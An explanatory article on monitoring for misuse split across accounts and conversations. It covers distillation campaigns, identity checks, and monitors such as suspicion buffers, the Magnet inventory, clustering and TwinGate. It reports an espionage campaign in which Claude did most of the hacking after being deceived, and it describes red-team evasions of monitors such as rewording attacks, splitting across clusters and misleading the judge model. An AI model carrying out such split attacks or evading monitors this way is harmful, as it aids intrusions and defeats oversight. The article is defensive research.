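Correctly linked accounts can still contain requests made for different purposes. Anthropic describes a commercial proxy service that resold access to Claude, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A monitor that treated this network as one actor would group those customers with the AI company doing the distillation.

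A larger case followed within months. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, which a programmer working with Claude all day could easily send. Alibaba had no comment, according to Eastland in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*.

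In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's February announcement, and dates the start of the activity to late 2024 or earlier. The agencies advise AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for single subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the advisory, including round-the-clock use, coordinated behaviour across pools of accounts and sudden changes in identifying metadata.

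Most of these signs have innocent explanations too. A hospital may run automated jobs all night, and a developer who has just bought a subscription may use all of it on the first day. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the advisory gives a false-positive rate for the links. The advisory supports Anthropic's claims, but it is hard to treat as independent confirmation because the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the AI companies.

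People also disagree about whether distillation is a harm at all. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. The US agencies agree that the technique is legitimate in itself, and Anthropic says that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models. The agencies and Anthropic object to the scale and the unauthorised access. A Reuters report, which NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, notes that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

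Anthropic argues that copied models put the public at risk because they are unlikely to keep safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development. That is plausible, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals, and a purely commercial loss would be a narrower harm. Linking accounts can show that hundreds of them act together, but it cannot establish what harm, if any, results. An academic group that collected answers with permission might produce much the same traffic.

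Small projects wouldn't necessarily stand out either. The NDTV article describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to help train another model. Seven or eight average accounts in Anthropic's February case produced about as many.

### When nothing links the accounts

In all these cases, the operators' accounts had something in common. Sun and colleagues prove that a provider cannot tell from traffic alone whether accounts with no detectable link are pooling their answers. Three accounts that ask for an invoice template, a payment reminder and a supplier list might belong to three small businesses or to one fraudster. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, a more capable monitor will not help. The provider needs evidence from outside those records, or it has to make extra accounts harder to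 get.

Another company's records may help link accounts. Some of Anthropic's attributions in February relied on industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms, and Eastland reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have begun to share information about distillation attempts. The NSA, CISA and FBI want AI companies to go further and compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. Such comparisons could expose an actor who uses a different company for each part of a task. They could also spread one company's false link to all the others, so that an honest user loses access to all of them at once.

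A charge for each new account can deter even a campaign that the provider never detects. Confirmation by text message, a common check on new accounts, is a weak barrier. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in Science, introduced an index of the prices of such confirmations for fake accounts on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Prices start at about 8 cents, according to Min (2025) in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds*. At that price, confirming 24,000 accounts would cost less than $2,000. Eight cents is the lowest price and isn't specific to any AI provider, but even a price ten times higher would be trivial for a company that trains AI models.

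A deposit of $10 per account would raise the bill to $240,000. The deposit would probably stop a small-time fraudster who needed hundreds of accounts. It might not stop an AI company, since $240,000 is small even compared with the $5.6 million that DeepSeek publicly quoted for training, a figure the US agencies consider misleadingly low. Every honest new user would also have to put down $10, which is a minor nuisance for some people but a real obstacle for a student in a poor country. If new accounts instead started with low limits that rose as they built up a record, honest users would have to wait but wouldn't need to put down money.

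Verified identity is stronger because it can limit how many accounts one person holds. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to blocked access. If every account needed this check, an operator with 24,000 accounts would need documents from 24,000 people. People could still lend their documents or pool their answers, but a campaign would have to recruit them.

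Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar check, in which some users must show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds this data. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is and to meet its legal and safety obligations. The page does not mention a limit of one account per person, so the check may do less to link accounts than OpenAI's.

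Honest people can fail these checks. Both companies refuse photocopies, digital IDs and temporary paper documents, so a person whose only valid ID is on a phone cannot pass. OpenAI accepts documents only from supported countries, and nobody can manually override a failed result. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether a Russian ID would disqualify its holder regardless of where that person lived, though the question is not evidence that OpenAI turned anyone away. The checks may also deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a worker who wants to ask how to report an employer.

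Both companies reduce this burden by asking for identification only for certain uses, and people who fail OpenAI's check keep the access they already had. That seems a reasonable compromise for the most dangerous capabilities, but it helps less against split misuse, because each part of the task looks harmless and may never require a verified account. Sun and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which could in principle let people prove, without revealing who they are, that they have not already opened an account. Somebody would still have to issue the credentials, and anyone the issuer turned down would be in the same position as a person without a passport.

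## Detecting a task split across one account's conversations

Suppose a fraudster uses one account to ask for an invoice template in March and a supplier list in April. The provider doesn't need to link accounts, but it must decide what to keep from the March conversation so that a monitor can use it in April.

A provider could keep an account's full history and have a language model read it whenever a new request arrives. That would be expensive for heavy users, and the model might miss a few harmful parts among hundreds of ordinary requests. Researchers have therefore tested monitors that keep or consult a shorter record, such as the latest requests, the most suspicious ones or a list of what the account has obtained.

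### The latest requests or the most suspicious ones

A rolling window holds an account's last k requests. Each new request replaces the oldest, and a monitor reads the whole window at once. Brown and colleagues tested a window of 30 requests, assuming a monitor could read about 32,000 tokens and a request might take about 1,000. The window worked well when half of an account's requests were fragments of harmful tasks, but did worse as the fragments became rarer.

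A busy bookkeeper might send 30 requests in an afternoon, so the March template would fall outside the window long before April. Many current models can read far more than 32,000 tokens, but a longer window only delays the loss.

Brown and colleagues proposed a suspicion buffer instead. A classifier scores each request on its own, and the buffer keeps the 30 highest-scoring requests, however old they are. A language model reads the buffer, starting with the most suspicious request, and labels the account harmful or harmless. The provider refuses later requests from accounts labeled harmful. The system stores only 30 requests per account, and each check needs one extra call to a model.

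The buffer's benefit depended heavily on the model that read it. With a version of Llama Guard 3 trained on similar fragments, the AUC rose only from 0.76 for single requests to 0.79 for accounts. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

That is a real improvement, but it is not accurate enough to justify blocking people automatically. With the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful accounts, the buffer's precision was between 13% and 19%, so more than four in five flags were wrong. (The same results list a "false-positive rate" of 81% to 87%, but those figures are simply one minus precision.)

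Precision stayed in that range even when only one request in 4,000 was harmful, while the precision of flags on single requests fell almost to zero. This steadiness is hard to interpret because the main experiment sampled at most 400 requests per account. At that rate of harm, about nine in ten "harmful" accounts with 400 requests would contain no harmful request, so no monitor could catch 90% of the harmful accounts by recognising fragments. Unless the test used longer histories at that setting, the monitor was probably flagging most accounts, harmful or not.

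The buffer also depends on harmful fragments looking more suspicious on average than ordinary requests, which Brown and colleagues state as an assumption. The fraudster's invoice template is worded like anyone else's, so it would get a low score and probably never enter the buffer.

### Reading the whole history

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a buffer with a monitor that reads everything. The test used 54 synthetic scenarios, each involving an AI agent with a written policy, such as a customer-support agent that must not reveal internal systems. Of these, 26 were attacks, 14 were ordinary work, and 14 were harmless but resembled attacks, for example a long run of routine approvals followed by a request for one more.

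The first monitor judged each conversation separately and flagged the scenario if any conversation broke the policy. The second read the full log in order. The third read a buffer of up to 50 entries, ranked by how unusual they were. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Azarafrooz then repeated the test with the attacks reworded so that fewer conversations looked suspicious on their own.

| What the monitor read | Attacks caught, original wording | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms on ordinary work | False alarms on work resembling an attack |
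|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| A buffer of up to 50 entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Azarafrooz concludes that the model missed attacks in the full log because harmless material diluted the signal. Lack of room was not the cause, since even the longest log took up less than 15% of the model's context window. In six of the reworded attacks, the model flagged a violation when given a single conversation but missed the attack when given the whole log.

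The monitor that read one conversation at a time caught all of the original attacks, so they were not aggregate harm. It found nothing wrong with any single conversation in 12 of the reworded attacks, which makes those 12 more relevant. Monitoring the full log caught five of them, and monitoring the buffer caught six. Nearly all of the buffer's advantage on the reworded set therefore came from attacks that a check on single conversations could also catch.

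It is also unclear whether the buffer helped by leaving messages out. Each attack scenario contained 22 to 40 messages, so a buffer with room for 50 entries may not have had to discard any. The system also merged similar messages and gave the model different instructions than it did for the full log, and either change could explain some of the improvement.

The false-alarm figures are also imprecise, because there are only 14 scenarios in a group. On work resembling an attack, the buffer produced false alarms in 3 of 14 scenarios (95% confidence interval about 8% to 48%), and the full log in 7 of 14 (about 27% to 73%). Azarafrooz describes all the results as directional for this reason. They still suggest that a provider cannot solve the problem just by giving a monitor a longer history.

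A buffer may also require more computation than expected from its size. A model can reuse earlier computation for the part of its input that comes before the first change. Brown and colleagues expected a buffer to change less often than a rolling window, but in Azarafrooz's test, on average only about 44% of the buffer was reusable from one check to the next.

### Compressed histories and searches

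A compressed history is a shorter version of the full record, either a written summary, such as the safety notes that OpenAI keeps about earlier warning signs, or a selection of messages. A summary's writer has to decide what matters before knowing what the user will ask next. In March, "asked for help with bookkeeping" would be a fair summary of the fraudster's conversation, but it would omit that the invoice template carried another company's name, which becomes important by April.

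Isak and Dressman tested a system that turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The system compares each message with descriptions of known kinds of attack, keeps the 20 closest matches and asks a language model for one verdict on the whole set. This is much like the suspicion buffer, except that it selects messages by their similarity to known attacks instead of by a classifier's harm score.

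A monitor can also keep the account's history and search it when a new request arrives. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, trained a small search model to find earlier requests that serve the same goal, even if their subjects differ. In their harmless example, someone building a robot might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. An ordinary search for similar text could miss the connection. A second model then reads the new request together with the earlier ones and judges what task they support.

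In their tests, the second model recognised more harmful tasks when it was given more earlier requests. With one earlier request, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had a recall of 52% and a precision of 92%. With five, it had a recall of 74% and a precision of 91%. When the researchers skipped the search and supplied five requests from the same task, recall was still only 77%, so most of the remaining misses came from the model's judgement, not from the search. A larger version of Qwen3 had a lower recall, 59%, with the five requests that the search found.

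The search was less reliable when requests from different tasks looked alike. Liao and colleagues hid the parts of each task among 50,000 real user queries, and the top result belonged to the right task about 96% of the time. This fell to 77% when they added five similar-looking requests from other tasks for each search. In the hardest version of this test, the top result for harmful tasks belonged to the right task 51% to 62% of the time, depending on which of five search models they used.

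Liao and colleagues warn that a wrong match can hurt an innocent user, because the second model may interpret unrelated requests as parts of a harmful plan. Their test bank pooled requests from many tasks, whereas a search within one account would include fewer requests from other people. But one person's requests often concern the same line of work, so the account may still contain many similar requests that belong to separate tasks.

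### An inventory of what the account has obtained

Isak and Dressman's own system, Magnet, keeps a list of what the account has obtained instead of a selection of messages. Experts first write down kinds of harmful task and the components each requires. After every conversation, a language model reads only the assistant's side and produces a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each component the assistant supplied and a zero for each it did not.

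Magnet then merges the rows with a logical OR, so an entry in the account's inventory is 1 if it was 1 in any conversation. In symbols, V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ, where vⱼ is the row for conversation j and V is the inventory. For each task on the list, let R be the set of components it requires. Magnet flags the account if the share of R present in V reaches a chosen threshold for any task.

For example, suppose the list has five components, A to E. Task X requires A, B, C and D, task Y requires D and E, and the threshold is 75%.

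| Conversation | Its row (A B C D E) | Inventory afterwards | Share of X | Share of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| 5 | 0 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |

Conversation 2 is ordinary and adds nothing to the inventory. Conversation 4 supplies A, which the inventory already has. Conversation 5 brings the total to three of X's four components, or 75%, so Magnet flags the account before it has obtained D. A reviewer sees which components the account has and which one is missing, which is easier to check than a score alone.

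The inventory records which components are present, whereas a total of separate scores does not. It can also include components that no classifier would flag, such as an invoice template that could be part of a false-billing scheme. Because the inventory consists of ones and zeros, the provider can update it without keeping the text of every conversation, though reviewers would still need some of that text to check whether an entry was correct.

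A mistake also stays in the inventory permanently. Suppose the model wrongly records any given component in one conversation out of 1,000, and these mistakes are independent. For a task with four components and a 75% threshold, the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless account is about 0.3% after 100 conversations but about 53% after 1,000. A provider could let old entries expire, but a patient user could then wait for them to expire before continuing. It could instead record a component only after finding it in two conversations, which would reduce false entries but miss anything the user obtained only once.

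### The comparison on 336 scenarios

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with their compressed history and with a detector that judged each conversation separately. All three used the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash and the same expert-written list of components.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation at a time | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
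| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

(Magnet's precision follows from its recall and its F1 score.)

Compared with judging conversations separately, using even the compressed history of the account raised recall by more than 27 percentage points at almost the same precision. Magnet's lead over the compressed history is much smaller, at three percentage points of recall. Isak and Dressman aimed for a balanced test set, and if about half of the 336 scenarios were harmful, that lead amounts to about five cases. Another sample of that size could easily put the compressed history ahead.

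The harmful scenarios came from automated attempts at two tasks, phishing and making an incendiary device. A language model scored the combined results against a checklist, and an attempt counted as harmful if it met at least half the items. The harmless scenarios came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and from failed attempts.

Those labels may have favoured Magnet. The checklist measured how much of a task an attempt achieved, which is close to what Magnet's inventory measures. If a detector flagged someone who tried and failed to build a phishing kit, the test would have counted a false positive, although a provider would probably want to know about that person. A test that labelled scenarios by what the user was trying to do might rank the detectors differently.

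Two kinds of harm are also too few to show that the method works generally. Magnet can detect a task only if an expert has already listed its components, and phishing is easier to divide into recognisable products than many other harms. The campaigner who wants 40,000 letters about a housing plan gets the same component 40,000 times, which an OR records as a single 1, so Magnet would need a separate count to detect the campaign.

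The attempts were also non-adaptive, meaning nobody changed their behaviour in response to the monitor. All the activity stayed under one user ID, whereas a real actor might use several accounts. The 75% recall therefore best reflects performance against people who do not know about the monitor or do not try to avoid it.

Isak and Dressman found that adding harmless conversations to the attack scenarios made little difference to any of the detectors. Repeating the messages of one attack conversation 25 times cut the compressed history's recall from 59% to 43%, because the copies took up places among its 20 messages. Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%.

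Magnet's recall varied between 62% and 73% across the levels of repetition. Exact copies cannot change the result of an OR, so this variation must come from the model's inconsistent reading or from the sampling, and differences of about ten points in this test may mean little. The compressed history's drop was somewhat larger and has a clear cause, but a provider could probably prevent much of it by removing near-copies before choosing the 20 messages.

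### Stated purpose and what the user obtained

Isak and Dressman argue that monitors should track what an account has obtained (capability) separately from what the user seems to want (intent). Anyone can type an innocent reason for a request, but a finished product in the assistant's answer is harder to disguise. Azarafrooz's benchmark also penalises monitors for trusting stated reasons too readily. It counts an attack as missed if a monitor withdraws a correct flag because a later message describes the activity as an authorised exercise.

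Pramod and colleagues provide some evidence for monitoring what an assistant does. They gave two monitors the same full transcripts and asked one to judge the intent behind the tasks and the other to judge the assistant's current action. On divided tasks the two did almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.95. In prompt injection, an outsider hides a harmful instruction in material the assistant reads, such as an email, so the user may have no harmful intent. On these attacks the intent monitor's AUC was only 0.52, while the action monitor's was 0.985. The study used single transcripts, so it does not test this approach across conversations.

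A monitor instructed to judge actions may not do so. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the divided tasks in which the assistant refused at the first harmful step, so the user obtained nothing harmful. With most of the models tested, monitors instructed to judge the action still flagged between 28% and 48% of these refusals. If the model that fills in Magnet's rows made the same mistake, it would record components that accounts never received.

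Partial refusals create the opposite problem. They can still include useful material, so a monitor that assumes every refusal gave the user nothing will leave that material out of the inventory. The monitor has to read what each answer contains. When Liao and colleagues asked models the separate parts of 600 harmful tasks, GPT-5.2 refused about 2% of the questions completely and another 19% in part.

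A refused request is still evidence of intent. Someone who asks for a phishing kit, gets a refusal and then asks for ordinary web-design help deserves more attention than a web designer who never made such a request. An inventory alone does not distinguish the two. Isak and Dressman accept this and propose keeping intent and capability as separate signals that a provider can combine.

The hardest cases involve professionals whose work requires the same components as a crime. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and find weaknesses. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists penetration testing, exploit development and malware analysis among the authorised work that its programme supports. A tester's account might correctly fill every entry for a cyberattack within weeks, and the only mistake would be to infer that the tester was a criminal.

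Reading the assistant's answers more accurately cannot prevent that mistake, because the tester and the criminal may have obtained exactly the same things. Magnet's 95% precision is little guide to how often the mistake would happen, because its harmless scenarios were ordinary conversations and failed attacks, not the accounts of professionals who had legitimately obtained every component. The number of false alarms in real use would depend heavily on how many such professionals there are for each criminal.

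Wrong flags can have lasting consequences. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that its checks may occasionally flag legitimate activity. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that OpenAI can block the safety identifier a business assigns to a user over suspicious biology or chemistry activity, but cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. A vaccine researcher flagged by mistake could lose access through that business's app, with no simple way to regain it.

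It therefore seems sensible to use the inventory to decide which accounts to examine, and to look for other evidence before restricting them. A tester's claim to have permission proves little by itself, but a verified employer or a contract with the company under test is harder to fake. Verification should count only for the work it covers. A verified penetration tester can reasonably have a higher threshold for the components of a cyberattack, but not for those of a false-billing scheme.

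## Detecting a task split across many accounts

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

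The work ran over many sessions, and Anthropic says that each piece looked legitimate in isolation. Only the hackers' own software tracked the whole attack and combined the results. The hackers also used ordinary deception, falsely claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Some of the later tasks, such as extracting passwords from a company's database, would have alarmed a careful reviewer who doubted that claim, so the campaign was only partly a case of aggregate harm.

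Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, but does not say which measurement triggered it. At the attack's peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands per second in its public summary and corrected the figure a day later. The hackers also sent Claude far more data than it wrote back, which suggested that Claude was sorting through stolen files.

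Anthropic cites the speed and the lopsided data as evidence that software was running the attack. A monitor could measure both without judging the content of any request, but a law firm that has Claude summarise its archive overnight would produce similar measurements.

SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports from a congressional hearing that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Anthropic then spent ten days determining the operation's extent, banning accounts as it identified them and using Claude to analyse the records. SANS calls two weeks fast for a case this complex, but it was a long time for the targets because, in one example, Claude took only one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness.

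The case shows that a provider can reconstruct a campaign from separate sessions once something has alerted it. It gives little idea of how often a provider would be alerted, because nobody knows how many similar campaigns Anthropic missed. Anthropic does not say how many accounts the hackers used. After the case, it began prototyping systems to detect such attacks earlier.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that this way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. In one case, criminals spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an AI access key stolen in an earlier break-in. The payment details for such a key lead to its rightful owner, whose innocent requests may appear in the same account as the criminals'. A provider facing such misuse needs a way to group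 requests by content as well as by apparent sender.

### Clustering requests as they arrive

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that groups related requests from different accounts while the traffic is still arriving. It handles each request in five steps:

1. A fast model scores how suspicious the request looks by itself.
2. Another model turns the request into a vector, the same kind of embedding that some single-account monitors use to find similar messages.
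3. The monitor compares this vector with the centre of each existing cluster of requests and finds the nearest, along with any closely related clusters.
4. The cluster stores its most suspicious entries and discards duplicates.
5. If the new request or its cluster has gathered enough suspicious evidence, a larger language model reads the stored entries together and decides whether to allow or block the request.

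To see how weak evidence accumulates, suppose the monitor calls the larger model when the scores stored in a cluster add up to 1.0.

| Request | Account | Score | Nearest cluster | Cluster total afterwards | Larger model called? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.3 | 17 | 0.3 | No |
| 2 | B | 0.1 | 42 | 0.1 | No |
| 3 | C | 0.4 | 17 | 0.7 | No |
| 4 (a copy of request 1) | A | 0.3 | 17 | 0.7 | No |
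| 5 | D | 0.4 | 17 | 1.1 | Yes |

No request scores above 0.4, and no account sends more than one distinct request. A check on single conversations would probably pass every request, and so would a monitor that kept a separate history for each account.

The larger model receives a summary of the cluster, followed by the stored entries with their scores and session numbers. It is instructed to give more weight to related steps in several sessions than to repetition in one, and not to block a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or security patches. According to the instructions, the policy is deliberately conservative and may still block legitimate defensive work.

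### Why the monitor compares requests with cluster centres

A monitor could group earlier requests into clusters and compare each new request with the cluster centres rather than with every earlier request. If it had stored ten million requests in 20,000 clusters, each new request would require 20,000 comparisons instead of ten million, or 500 times fewer.

Keeping the centres up to date can be cheap too. If a centre c is the average of n vectors, adding a new vector x moves it to

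c + (x − c) / (n + 1).

The monitor can calculate this without rereading the n earlier requests or regrouping everything from scratch. Comparing every pair of 20,000 centres would take about 200 million comparisons, and doubling the number of centres would quadruple the comparisons. In Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' analysis, the computation needed to place a request grew only in proportion to the number of clusters, and the monitor's memory use grew at about the same rate.

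Comparing a new request only with cluster centres takes fewer comparisons, but an average can hide differences within a cluster. A new request might closely resemble one stored request and still be far from the centre of the stored request's cluster. A monitor that used only centres might then assign the new request to a different cluster and miss a resemblance that comparing individual requests would reveal.

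Most requests never reach the larger, slower model, so the added delay was negligible for about 99% of user traffic.

### What the monitor caught

To test the monitor, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built an attack in which several AI agents worked on hard cybersecurity exercises, with each agent seeing only a small part of the exercise. A standard monitor, which scores one agent's record at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack. The researchers then mixed attack conversations into simulated traffic, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation.

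| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

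Clustering helped at both levels of background traffic. With 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation, clustering raised the share of campaigns detected by about 11 percentage points at the same false-positive rate. When the researchers set both monitors to catch 85% of campaigns, the clustering monitor wrongly flagged fewer than half as many harmless conversations as the other.

The standard monitor caught 75% of campaigns in the lighter traffic without comparing conversations, so most of those campaigns must have included at least one conversation that looked suspicious by itself. The clustering monitor's advantage over the standard one is therefore a better measure of how much aggregate harm it can detect than its total recall is. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that this advantage shrinks when the background traffic grows very large.

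Clustering also caught campaigns sooner. At its more sensitive setting in the heavier traffic, it took 25.4 harmful steps to detect a campaign by the paper's measure, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. A campaign may have done serious damage by then, but stopping it could still prevent the worst, because clustering tended to flag campaigns before their most harmful stages.

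### How far the test is from real traffic

If there are 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1.47% raises about 1.5 false flags per attack conversation. Even if it flags every attack conversation, only about 40% of its flags are correct. If the ratio is 10,000 to one, it raises 147 false flags per attack conversation, and fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

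Nobody has published the true ratio for a large AI service. Anthropic based an analysis of cyber misuse on 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, which would be about one in 12,000 on a service with ten million accounts. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic can count only the misuse it found and a banned account may have sent thousands of harmful requests. Still, it suggests that a ratio of 100 to 1 is far more favourable than the ratio in a whole service's traffic.

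A provider could improve the ratio by filtering the traffic first. Suppose there are 10,000 harmless conversations for each attack conversation, and a simple classifier removes 99% of the harmless ones without losing any attacks. The clustering monitor would then see 100 to 1, as in the test, and produce about 1.5 false flags per attack conversation instead of 147. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say their method works best when a provider can filter traffic this way.

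Filtering would also make the remaining traffic harder to judge. A classifier for cybersecurity content removes recipes and holiday plans but keeps the work of penetration testers, students and network administrators. The false-positive rate on those conversations could easily be higher than 1.47%.

The search test by Liao and colleagues suggests that similar-looking requests reduce accuracy more than sheer volume does. Adding the parts of 24 competing tasks to their 50,000 user queries lowered the search model's accuracy by only about five percentage points, while adding a handful of similar-looking requests for each search lowered it by nearly 20. The monitor's results at 100 to 1 therefore depend heavily on what the 100 harmless conversations are about, and a provider would need to repeat the test on its own security traffic before relying on those results.

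### Two months of adversarial testing

Six people who knew how the monitor worked spent two months trying to get past successive versions of it, making more than 100,000 attempts from 1,159 user IDs. They could also see how the monitor scored and grouped their requests, so they had more information than most real attackers would have.

The testers found two main weaknesses. Parts of one campaign sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the call to the larger model. Ambiguous entries also stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms. The researchers then changed the monitor to match each request to several related clusters, and to remove duplicates and rank the entries before passing them to the larger model.

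In the tests, the monitor also unexpectedly caught many jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, even when they involved no divided task. People developing a jailbreak tend to try variations of it, often from different accounts, and the monitor could examine those variations together. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within one conversation, the rate stopped rising after about 8,000 tokens.

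The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which attackers tried to mislead the larger model about the evidence it was given. It also caught all 29 sessions in which somebody split a task within one conversation. All of these sessions contained attacks, so the figures don't measure false alarms. An innocent team working on one problem across many sessions also builds up related activity, and the monitor would be much less useful if it rated that activity as increasingly suspicious too.

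Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say that an attacker who works very hard to disguise a task can still hide evidence and complete part of it.

### Grouping requests by their purpose

Clustering similar text works best when the parts of a task resemble one another. The requests in one cyberattack may well mention the same kinds of systems and tools. But the parts of a false-billing scheme concern different subjects, so they would probably fall into different clusters.

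Some researchers have therefore trained models to place requests close together when they serve the same purpose. Liao and colleagues trained a search model with only 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). When requests were reworded, its top ten results included 65% of the related ones. The best general-purpose model they tried was more than 25 times larger but found 59%, so training for the right kind of similarity mattered more than size.

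*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a monitor that receives no account information. The monitor, also called TwinGate, reads only the text of each request and the record of earlier ones. It uses one model to compare the literal meaning of requests and another to compare their apparent purpose.

The researchers trained the purpose model on harmful tasks that they had already divided into parts. Let zᵢ be the vector for one part, and let P be the set of other texts from the same task. The model learns by reducing the quantity

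Lᵢ = −(1/|P|) × Σ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) ].

The first sum runs over the texts p in P, and the sum in the denominator runs over every other request j in the training batch, including harmless ones. The product zᵢ·zⱼ measures how close two vectors are, and the constant τ controls how strongly differences in closeness affect L. Suppose τ is 0.1 and a batch contains one related text and nine harmless requests. L is about 0.003 if the related text has a closeness of 0.9 and the harmless requests have 0.1, but about 2.3 if all ten have 0.1. Reducing L therefore moves the vectors for parts of the same task closer together and farther from those for harmless requests.

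Only harmful requests take the role of i, so the training never pulls harmless requests, such as those about cooking, programming and travel, towards one another. When the researchers treated harmful and harmless tasks alike in training, accuracy fell sharply. They also included a statement of each complete harmful task in the training data, because two parts of a task may have no visible connection even though each is related to the whole.

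When a new request arrives, TwinGate first searches for an earlier request with nearly the same literal meaning. If it finds one, it repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the new request if its apparent purpose is close enough to that of an earlier request, and allows it if not.

Repeating earlier decisions protects common questions from being blocked. If TwinGate allowed the first polite invoice reminder, it would also allow the thousands that follow, including the fraudster's. But if TwinGate wrongly blocks one person's question, anyone who later asks nearly the same question will also get no answer.

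The purpose check can also group requests from unrelated people. If two people have good reasons to ask about different parts of a sensitive subject, TwinGate could allow the first person's request and block the second's.

### How TwinGate compares

TwinGate blocked at least one request in more than 76% of harmful tasks and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. An earlier monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests had a false-positive rate above 10%. The tests used tasks that TwinGate had not seen in training. The same models wrote the split versions of both harmful and harmless tasks, so TwinGate could not succeed just by recognising a model's writing style.

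Users can obtain some answers before their first blocked request. In one test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, after the user had received between one and two answers. Requiring two similar earlier requests before blocking would better protect innocent users, but it delayed the first block to request 3.40 and reduced recall from 77% to 73%. Requiring three reduced recall to 51%.

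TwinGate's 0.2% false-positive rate is a share of harmless requests, while the clustering monitor's 1.47% is a share of harmless conversations, so the two can't be compared directly. If each harmless conversation contained ten requests, and each request had an independent 0.2% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 2% of those conversations would include at least one wrong block. The tests also used different attacks and different background traffic, so we can't tell from them which monitor is better.

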